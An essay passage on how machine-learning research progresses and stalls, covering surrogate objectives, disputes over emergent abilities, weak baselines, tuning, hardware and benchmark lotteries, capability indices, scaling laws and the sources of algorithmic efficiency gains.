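Each player always moves in the direction that is best at that moment, but the other player's move changes which direction is best. If both players instead work out where a trial step would take them and use the slope there, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about half a per cent per step.

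Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, have the same structure. A generator makes images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator's objective is to fool the discriminator. Early versions were hard to train. A generator might produce only one kind of image until the discriminator learned to reject it, then switch to another. Lehman and Stanley describe a similar problem in simulated evolution, where competing species can cycle through the same behaviours without improving.

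Neither network's loss was a reliable measure of progress, because a generator's loss can rise when its images get worse or when the discriminator gets better. Researchers made training steadier by limiting how sharply the discriminator's output could change in response to small changes in an image. Even so, when DeepMind researchers built a very large version called BigGAN in 2018, its training eventually collapsed, so they used a copy saved before the collapse.

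Diffusion models avoid the contest between two networks that GANs are trained on. Researchers add random noise to a photograph and train a single network to predict the noise, so the target stays fixed. In 2021 OpenAI researchers compared a diffusion model with BigGAN on a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. The diffusion model scored 4.59 and BigGAN 6.95, where lower is better. The new objective was much easier to optimise, though it served the same goal of making realistic images.

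### Replacing the objective

A researcher who trains an image classifier usually wants it to make as few errors as possible, but the number of errors is hard to optimise directly because it can stay flat while the network improves, then change suddenly. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong label 70 per cent. Raising the right label to 40 per cent is progress, but the answer is still wrong, so the number of errors doesn't change.

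Researchers therefore train on a surrogate objective, a smoother quantity that usually improves along with the one they care about. For classifiers, they usually use the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. In this example it falls from 1.20 to 0.92, so the algorithm has a slope to follow. A few very confident mistakes can still raise this loss even while the number of errors falls, because a single example with a probability of 0.1 per cent adds as much to it as ten examples with 50 per cent.

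A smooth loss doesn't help with every flat objective. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a smooth loss for hidden parity, the gradient still contained almost no information. In another experiment, they sped up learning by changing the task instead. They showed a network several pictures of a line that sloped up or down, and the answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping down was odd or even. When they trained the network only on the final answer, it learned slowly, and with enough pictures it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. When they also trained it to label each picture, it needed only 2,500 steps.

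Those extra labels are easy to produce for lines but expensive for language. For a long time, researchers trained a separate model for each language task on sentences that people had labelled by hand. One standard task is to judge whether an English sentence is grammatical, with a training set of about 8,500 sentences. The best published score in early 2018 was 35.0, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

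That year OpenAI trained a network to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it on the labelled sentences. It scored 45.4. A few months later Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, scored 60.5. Text needs no separate labels for this kind of training, because the right answer is a word already in the text, so the amount of training data could grow enormously.

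Next-word prediction probably also gives a better slope, because the model doesn't have to learn everything at once. It can lower its loss a little by learning which words are common, then by learning grammar, and later by learning facts. Some texts work through a calculation line by line, and predicting each line is similar to labelling each picture in the sloping-lines experiment.

Training a model to predict text also makes sparse rewards easier to use. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, often rewarding only a correct final answer. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 6 per cent chance of earning any reward in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in ten, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Training on text can raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten.

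### Are sudden abilities real?

A dispute about large language models centres on the same distinction between smooth and abrupt measures. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If such abilities are common, researchers can infer little about a larger model from test scores that stay flat across smaller ones.

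In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to write out a number, and it gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with the same probability, its scores are:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Score on 5-digit answers | Score on 20-digit answers |
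|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The chance of getting each digit right can rise smoothly while the score on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the jumps disappeared.

A continuous measure can also hide a real jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises one such measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, though it has learned no more about the questions than the first. The score could therefore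 improve smoothly before a model can answer the questions, and hide the sudden change when it becomes able to.

Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks where this happens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in a continuous measure, the probability that models give to the correct word, both during training and from smaller to larger models. The researchers could also bring out an ability before it appeared naturally by altering a few of the components that direct a model's attention.

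This makes it unlikely that scoring alone explains those cases. It also fits the parity experiments, where behaviour changed suddenly after a long build-up inside the network. Overall loss can still fall smoothly if the model learns thousands of separate skills at different times, each quite abruptly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers still can't say which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal workings. Both sides give similar advice for judging whether a line of research has stalled. A score that gives partial credit may reveal progress that an all-or-nothing score misses, and measurements inside the network may reveal progress that neither score shows.

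### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same design twice do equally well when averaged over every possible objective function on a finite set of designs. On this average, hill climbing does no better than random search or a method that deliberately goes downhill.

Suppose there are three designs, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible objectives, all equally likely. Whichever design a searcher tests first is good in four of the eight. If it turns out to be bad, four objectives remain, and each of the other two designs is good in two of them. The first result therefore gives no information about the other designs.

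The average includes an enormous number of objectives that never arise in practice. With 20 yes-or-no choices there are about a million possible designs, and the number of ways to divide them into good and bad is 2 to the power of about a million. A page of computer code contains about 16,000 bits, so rules that fit on a page can describe only about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of those divisions, which is a negligible share. In nearly all the rest, two similar designs are no more likely to be both good or both bad than two very different ones.

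Real objectives arise from causes that make similar designs behave in similar ways. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel changes, and a slightly different set of weights usually gives a slightly different translation. The theorem means that a method can beat random search only by relying on some regularity of this kind, and that it can do worse where the regularity is missing. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal relied on there being a fairly direct route to it, and the dead ends in the hard maze made that assumption false.

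## Why do researchers stay on a path that has stopped paying?

Researchers can change their objective, their method or the problem itself, yet those in some fields have spent ten years or more on work whose results barely improved. They may not know that progress has stopped. Switching may also be worse for each researcher than staying, even if the field would gain from a change. And the available chips, software and tests may suit the established method so well that other methods look worse than they are.

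### Gains over weak baselines

Researchers can miss a stall even in a field with standard tests. Search-engine research has had such tests since 1992, when the US government began running the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). TREC supplies collections of documents, sample queries and judgements of which documents answer each query. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered the scores that researchers had published on these collections at two leading conferences since 1998. Researchers had claimed an improvement in dozens of experiments, often a statistically significant one, but Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that search technology had improved over the decade.

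Most researchers had measured their gains against a weak baseline, or comparison system, which was often worse than the median system originally entered in TREC. Suppose the best existing system scores 0.25 out of 1. One group raises a weak system from 0.17 to 0.20, and another raises a different one from 0.18 to 0.21. Each technique improves the system it was tested on, but the best score is still 0.25.

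*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports that 108 publications used 83 different test collections, because many researchers had combined or cut down the standard ones. This made the lack of progress harder to see. On one standard collection, the free search engine Terrier scored 0.248, beating all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

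*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) found this picture too bleak. The original charts mixed systems given a short query with systems given a full description of what the searcher wanted. Among the short-query systems, researchers had beaten the best original score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it.

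They confirmed the problem with weak baselines, though. They added six techniques for varying search results to 71 existing systems, and found that a significant gain on a weak system poorly predicted the effect on a strong one. Some strong systems even got worse. We would expect this on a rugged landscape, where a technique's effect depends on what else the system contains.

In music retrieval, where organisers published the best score on every task, researchers noticed that scores on some tasks had stopped improving and moved on to new problems. Search researchers were slower to change. Lin (2018) complained that they were still choosing convenient systems to compare their work with. A year later he recanted in print, because systems built on Google's BERT had produced real gains.

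### Old methods, properly tuned

Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers, so that a program can find, say, other photographs of the same species of bird. Its main design choice is the loss, the objective that training tries to lower. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested 13 losses with the same network and the same effort spent on tuning, and averaged ten runs of each. The table gives the share of test images whose closest match was of the right kind:

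| Images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The gains on cars and products are larger than the variation between runs, so there was some progress, but far less than a doubling.

The false gains came partly from a poor version of the contrastive loss in a 2016 paper. It used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images supplied 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later researchers mostly copied the low score instead of rerunning the old method. A widely cited 2017 paper also used a newer network than its competitors had. On the bird images, that network scored 48.7 per cent before any metric learning, and the older one scored 41.1 per cent. Most papers also chose their settings by checking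 results on the test images, which inflates the scores.

Tuning matters just as much for optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of weights. AdamW has been the usual optimiser for language models, though many papers claim that a new one trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on the largest model, with 1.2 billion weights, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model. A carefully tuned new optimiser could therefore have seemed twice as fast as that recipe even if it was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

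This result didn't settle the matter. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady advantage of about 1.4 times for models with up to 1.4 billion weights, provided that the settings are scaled correctly with model size. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites another comparison in which the optimiser Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one.

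Research on pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing weights, has an even more basic problem, which is that its results are hard to compare. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues examined 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020). More than a quarter compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with just one. The papers used 195 combinations of data set and network, and the most popular combination appeared in only 22 of them. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented methods from the 1980s. Pruning clearly works, but Blalock and colleagues couldn't tell how much it had improved in thirty years. This doesn't show that progress had stopped, but it would leave a researcher in the field unsure whether to stay.

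An article republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a similar case in recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. When researchers reproduced seven neural systems, six failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier once the simpler methods were also tuned.

### The best of many noisy results

The Transformer, a network design from 2017 built around attention, is the basis of nearly all large language models, and researchers have proposed many changes to it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the same software and tested them on translation and several other language tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in that same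 software.

Many of the other changes probably depend on details of the software in which their inventors tested them. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers often have to revise their rankings of methods when the experimental settings change. Bad code or poor tuning by Narang and colleagues is a less likely explanation for the results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on their first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer.

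In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They first trained the unmodified model three times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Its average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.21 percentage points across these runs. Compared with that noise, six changes seemed to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. Only two gains, of 0.9 and 0.7 points, remained after the researchers allowed for the number of changes tested. The design with the 0.7-point gain then failed to train at 3 billion weights.

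They had to make that allowance because the best of many noisy results tends to look good even if nothing works. Suppose that every change is useless and the scores vary as they did in those three runs. The best result will then look better than the true score by about this much on average:

| Useless changes tested | Apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 0.39 points |
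| 100 | 0.52 points |
| 1,000 | 0.67 points |

Four of the changes that failed the stricter test had gained about half a point each, which is what we would expect from the best of a hundred useless changes. A field that tried a hundred useless changes a year and published only the best would report about half a point of progress each year, or five points over ten years, without improving its systems.

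Even the 0.9-point gain is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues also trained that design three times, and calculated that noise alone would produce a difference this clear about once in 190 comparisons. With 19 changes tested, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is about 10 per cent.

Training the winning version again would expose most false gains, because a useless change has no advantage on average in a new run. But each run of the 1.2-billion-weight model took eight processors about 16 hours, and a group that trains everything three times can test only a third as many ideas. The score also depends on how an idea is programmed. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) describes twelve programs that carried out the same idea and scored between 86.25 and 87.5 per cent on a 160-question test, a difference of two questions.

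Misleading comparisons can therefore keep people working on small refinements for years, but they explain a stall across the whole field less well. Image recognition improved enormously while metric learning made little progress, and AlexNet's ten-point win was clear without repeated runs. Some small gains are also real. SwiGLU, a change to a network's units, did well in Narang and colleagues' tests and was part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues started from.

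### Why leaving is costly

Researchers who see that a method has stalled may still have good reasons to stay with it. In 1991 the organisational scholar James March distinguished exploitation (refining what already works) from exploration (trying something new). Exploitation usually produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to explore too little.

March illustrated this with a simulation in which 50 people had beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organisation had official beliefs, which it revised by learning from the people who were right more often than it was. The people, in turn, adopted the official beliefs. When they conformed quickly, everyone soon agreed, but they were wrong about more of the facts than when they conformed slowly, because people gave up correct but unusual beliefs before the organisation could learn them.

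Researchers who try unconventional ideas carry most of the risk themselves. Suppose 20 people each spend three years on a different idea, and each idea has a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent, which may be excellent odds for the field. But each person has a 95 per cent chance of ending the three years without a successful result. A student who needs two publications to get a job would be sensible to refine the standard method instead, even if it hardly improves any more.

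Some evidence suggests that researchers respond to this risk. In 2015 Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and sorted them by whether they linked chemicals in new ways or studied known links further. Papers that made new links were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. Biomedicine may differ from AI, where many experiments take days instead of years, but the neural network researchers who gave up in the 1960s faced much the same choice.

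Switching becomes easier once a new approach has its own institutions. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning in 2013, the year after AlexNet. The older machine-learning conferences had already published much of the work behind deep learning, so they had not completely excluded its researchers.

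### Can scientists share results too quickly?

Fast communication might make a group's exploration problem worse. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 people searching for good designs on one of Stuart Kauffman's NK landscapes. Each design had 20 yes-or-no parts, and each part's effect depended on five others. In every round, each person copied the best design among their contacts if it was better than their own. Otherwise, they changed one part of their own design and kept the change if it helped.

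When everyone could see everyone else's design, the group improved quickly and then got stuck, because all 100 people had soon copied the same design and climbed the same hill. When people stood in a line and saw only their neighbours' designs, the group did worse at first but better in the long run, because good designs spread slowly and others had time to climb different hills, some of them higher.

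Kevin Zollman, a philosopher, found a similar effect in 2010 in a model without hills. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, test the one they believe is better, and share the results with their contacts. If the better method has unlucky early results, everyone in a fully connected group may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, someone who hasn't heard about those results is probably still testing it. Stubborn scientists provide the same protection, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected takes far too long to agree.

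Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach samples found no bacteria living there, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of this kind of model and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, meaning there were few scientists, small experiments and two methods that were almost equally good. To see why, suppose the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. The new method will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of 1,000-trial tests, so a misleading result is nearly as likely as a correct one. If the new method works 60 per cent of the time, a misleading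 result is very unlikely, and sharing results widely does no harm.

Experiments with people also count against the simple version of the argument. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published the results of 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a landscape with a hard-to-find peak. Groups that communicated more efficiently did better, even though the landscape had features supposed to favour slow communication. The players decided for themselves when to copy and when to explore, and those decisions changed with the network.

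Many refinements in AI fall within the narrow range where Zollman's effect could matter. Everyone would notice a very large difference between two methods, but a half-point gain is hard to tell from noise of 0.2 points, so an unlucky first test could easily end interest in a useful change.

But Zollman's model gives each method a fixed success rate, whereas AI methods can improve as people work on them. Neural translation and the first hidden Markov models were worse than their rivals in early tests, and became better because people kept working on them. If everyone had chosen the method with the best current score, both would have been dropped, even if the scores had been measured perfectly. This is a better argument for keeping several groups on different methods than for slowing down communication.

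### The hardware lottery

How hard it is to explore a new idea also depends on the available equipment. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, although it isn't better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before researchers accepted deep neural networks. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors are good at following complicated instructions, but during this multiplication they spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Most of the specialised AI computers built in the 1980s suited logic programs instead.

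Software added to the difficulty. LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, were designed for symbols and rules, so writing a neural network in them was awkward. Convenient software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s, around the time researchers began to train them on graphics processors. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

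A good idea can look stalled because it is poorly matched to the hardware. Suppose each experiment on either of two ideas has a 5 per cent chance of producing an improvement. A group can run 100 experiments on the idea that suits its chips, but only five in the same time on the other, which runs 20 times slower. The chance of finding no improvement is 0.6 per cent for the first idea and 77 per cent for the second.

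The mismatch between neural networks and the available hardware explains only part of the delay. Even a computer built for neural networks, and a hundred times faster at training them than a fast 1990 workstation, would have needed about 15 years to train AlexNet.

Hooker warns that today's specialised chips could cause the same problem for future methods. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so companies design them for methods that already have customers. Her example is the capsule network, which was meant to be better at recognising objects from unusual angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips made for standard networks. Still, nobody has shown that capsule networks would be better with suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened with different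 hardware.

Shared equipment also has large benefits. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the same lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods researchers can use immediately. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study, describes a similar "software lottery" in language research. Several researchers recalled writing their programs from scratch for each project or using their own group's code. Today nearly everyone uses the same Python libraries, including most who strongly dislike Python. A new student can therefore test a variation on the standard model within days, but anything the libraries don't support takes much longer.

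### Benchmarks and a single approach

Shared tests, which made small gains visible in speech recognition, have a similar double effect. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA had enough money and authority to make these tests the norm in AI, which helped move the field from symbolic methods to machine learning.

In 2024 the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued that the result was an "epistemic monoculture", a field with a single accepted way of producing knowledge. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case. Benchmarks reward a few measurable qualities, above all accuracy, and deep learning can reliably raise accuracy with larger models and more data. Other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. If high-status publications require a record score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest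 research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), once a method becomes fashionable, more people tune it and adapt it to new tasks, which raises its scores further. A rival then has to compete with the original idea plus years of other people's improvements.

One objection is that the other approaches faded because they worked less well. People use deep learning every day to translate text and transcribe speech, so favourable tests alone don't explain its success. Benchmarks also helped deep learning when it was still out of favour. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people only started to change their minds after it achieved striking results on a familiar benchmark, ImageNet. He thinks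 that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later.

A benchmark can therefore speed up the switch to a new method once that method scores higher, but it doesn't help a method that still scores lower, as most of the new methods in speech recognition and translation did at first.

Several measures suggest that AI research has become more concentrated. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening, and that research involving companies covered a narrower range than purely academic work. The next year Koch and three colleagues looked at which data sets researchers used to compare methods, and found that more than half of the uses they counted were of data sets created by twelve institutions.

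More recent evidence is less direct. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015, in all four broad areas of science. The number using older statistical methods, such as linear regression, has stagnated or grown more slowly than the total. These figures measure how far deep learning has spread into other sciences, but not the variety of ideas within AI.

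The choice of optimiser is a narrower but clearer example of concentration within AI. Researchers had proposed many newer optimisers, but Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model, Kimi K2, whose developers had adopted one. This concentration has probably done little harm. If the new optimisers are 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, developers who stay with AdamW use 10 to 40 per cent more computing power for the same result, which is expensive but wouldn't stop progress. Neglecting a completely different approach could do much more harm, and nobody can measure that harm until someone has made the approach work.

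## How steady has progress been since 2012?

Metric learning made little progress for years after AlexNet, but the wider field kept improving. On the broadest measure available, the best AI systems have advanced at a nearly constant rate since late 2024. To keep up that pace, developers have used exponentially growing amounts of compute, the calculation done in training. A single design change in 2017 may account for most of the gains from better algorithms.

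### An index and a stopwatch

No single test can track AI for 14 years, because a test stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, combines dozens of tests using the framework in its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a statistical fit can estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

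The scale of the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary. The website Globaia explains that Epoch gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with others, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. These are some of the models that held the record:

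| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All 13 record-setting models up to June 2026 were within about two points of the fitted line, which is equivalent to about two months of progress. Extending the line to 3 December 2026 gives 168.8, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

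That is very steady, but the period is short. GPT-4 had held the record for almost a year when Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Someone looking at the index in February 2024 would have seen a plateau. Earlier models follow a separate line that rises by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI, in another analysis with data going back to December 2021, puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Progress was fairly steady both before and after this acceleration.

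The evidence for the first decade after AlexNet comes from single tasks. For example, OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mostly in software. In METR's table of January 2026, this time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold rise in 29 months. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and METR said that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its results are therefore good evidence of fast progress up to early 2026, but weak evidence about the months since.

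### Scaling laws

Part of the steadiness comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources spent on training it. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A common form is

L = E + A/Cᵅ,

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read.

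Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 per cent of the remaining loss above E, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

The curve is smooth and has no local optima, but it gets flatter along its whole length. It describes only one design, trained in one way, and doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

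### What the steady gains cost

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, which amounts to a more than million-fold increase over ten years.

Compute growth on this scale can produce a straight line on a chart of capability without any new ideas. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold. If compute grows 4.1-fold every year, the score rises by 6.1 points every year, but each year's gain takes about four times as much compute as the previous year's. If compute only doubled each year, the annual gain would drop to 3 points, and if compute stopped growing, the score would stop rising. Equal annual gains therefore don't show that each idea, or each unit of effort, contributed as much as the last.

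Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions. He compares this growth with NASA's. The agency's share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and it put people on the moon. Someone extending the curve in 1965 would have predicted a moon base, but the share then halved, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972.

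Progress has come from better methods as well as more compute. Epoch's framework suggests that each year developers can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before. This looks like the steady stream of small improvements that Robin Hanson expects, though it is less clear that the gains came from many separate ideas.

### Taking the innovations out again

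In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations and retraining. (They first released the study in November 2025, and the figures here are from a later revision.)

Researchers started with a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, such as an older way of encoding word order or a different optimiser. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 1.5 times as much, they credited the original component with a gain of 1.5. Most gains were smaller than 1.5, though a few approached 2. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training, hardly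 mattered.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the changes with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of recurrent network researchers commonly used for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes gave only a 7.9-fold one. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, brings the total to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

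Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers with 2017-style components at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a scaling law to each:

| Design | α | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
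| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the refinements since 2017 saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

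The other scale-dependent change was a correction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With 100 times the compute, their recipe makes the model 29 times as large but trains it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in a study known by the name of their model, Chinchilla, that size and text should grow equally, about tenfold each. Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly because its models were small and it left some of their weights out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues' formula shows how little the mistake mattered at first:

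| Training compute (operations) | Compute needed with Kaplan's recipe, relative to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |

At 2023 compute levels, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold, which gives a combined gain of about 3,400-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

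The exact percentage is not very reliable. The experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models they are meant to explain. Changing the measured gap between the LSTM's α and the transformer's by 25 per cent would change the total to 485 or 35,860, depending on the direction. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study did not test data sets, and the period it covers ends before reasoning models. But the two changes still account for most of the gain in the study's sensitivity tests, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do.

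If the finding is even roughly right, measured algorithmic efficiency can grow exponentially for years because developers are applying one old idea with growing compute budgets. Suppose that nobody invents anything and developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Their efficiency would rise by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

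It also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A method with a better α may perform no better than existing methods in a small experiment, or even worse, and a group that can afford only small experiments will drop it.

### Smooth performance, abrupt designs

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis and Thomas Kwa, two AI safety researchers, argued online about whether small changes to today's language models could add up to a fundamentally different kind of system. Ruthenis thought they couldn't. He argued that gradual change works for evolution and for training because genomes and weights provide a common material in which a series of small, useful steps can connect very different things, and that technology has no such material. Nobody invented the aeroplane by making small changes to carriages, he argued, and the path from simple neural networks to transformers wasn't continuous either.

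Kwa, who works at METR, replied that progress can be steady without a continuous space of designs, as long as there are many sources of improvement and each is small once researchers have used up the easy ones. He pointed to a public contest in which 21 innovations made the training of a small language model 15 times as fast. He said that several inventions had also led to the transformer, including LSTMs and skip connections (the residual connections of 2015), and that a plot of language models' performance over time shows a possible change of slope when the transformer arrived, but no jump.

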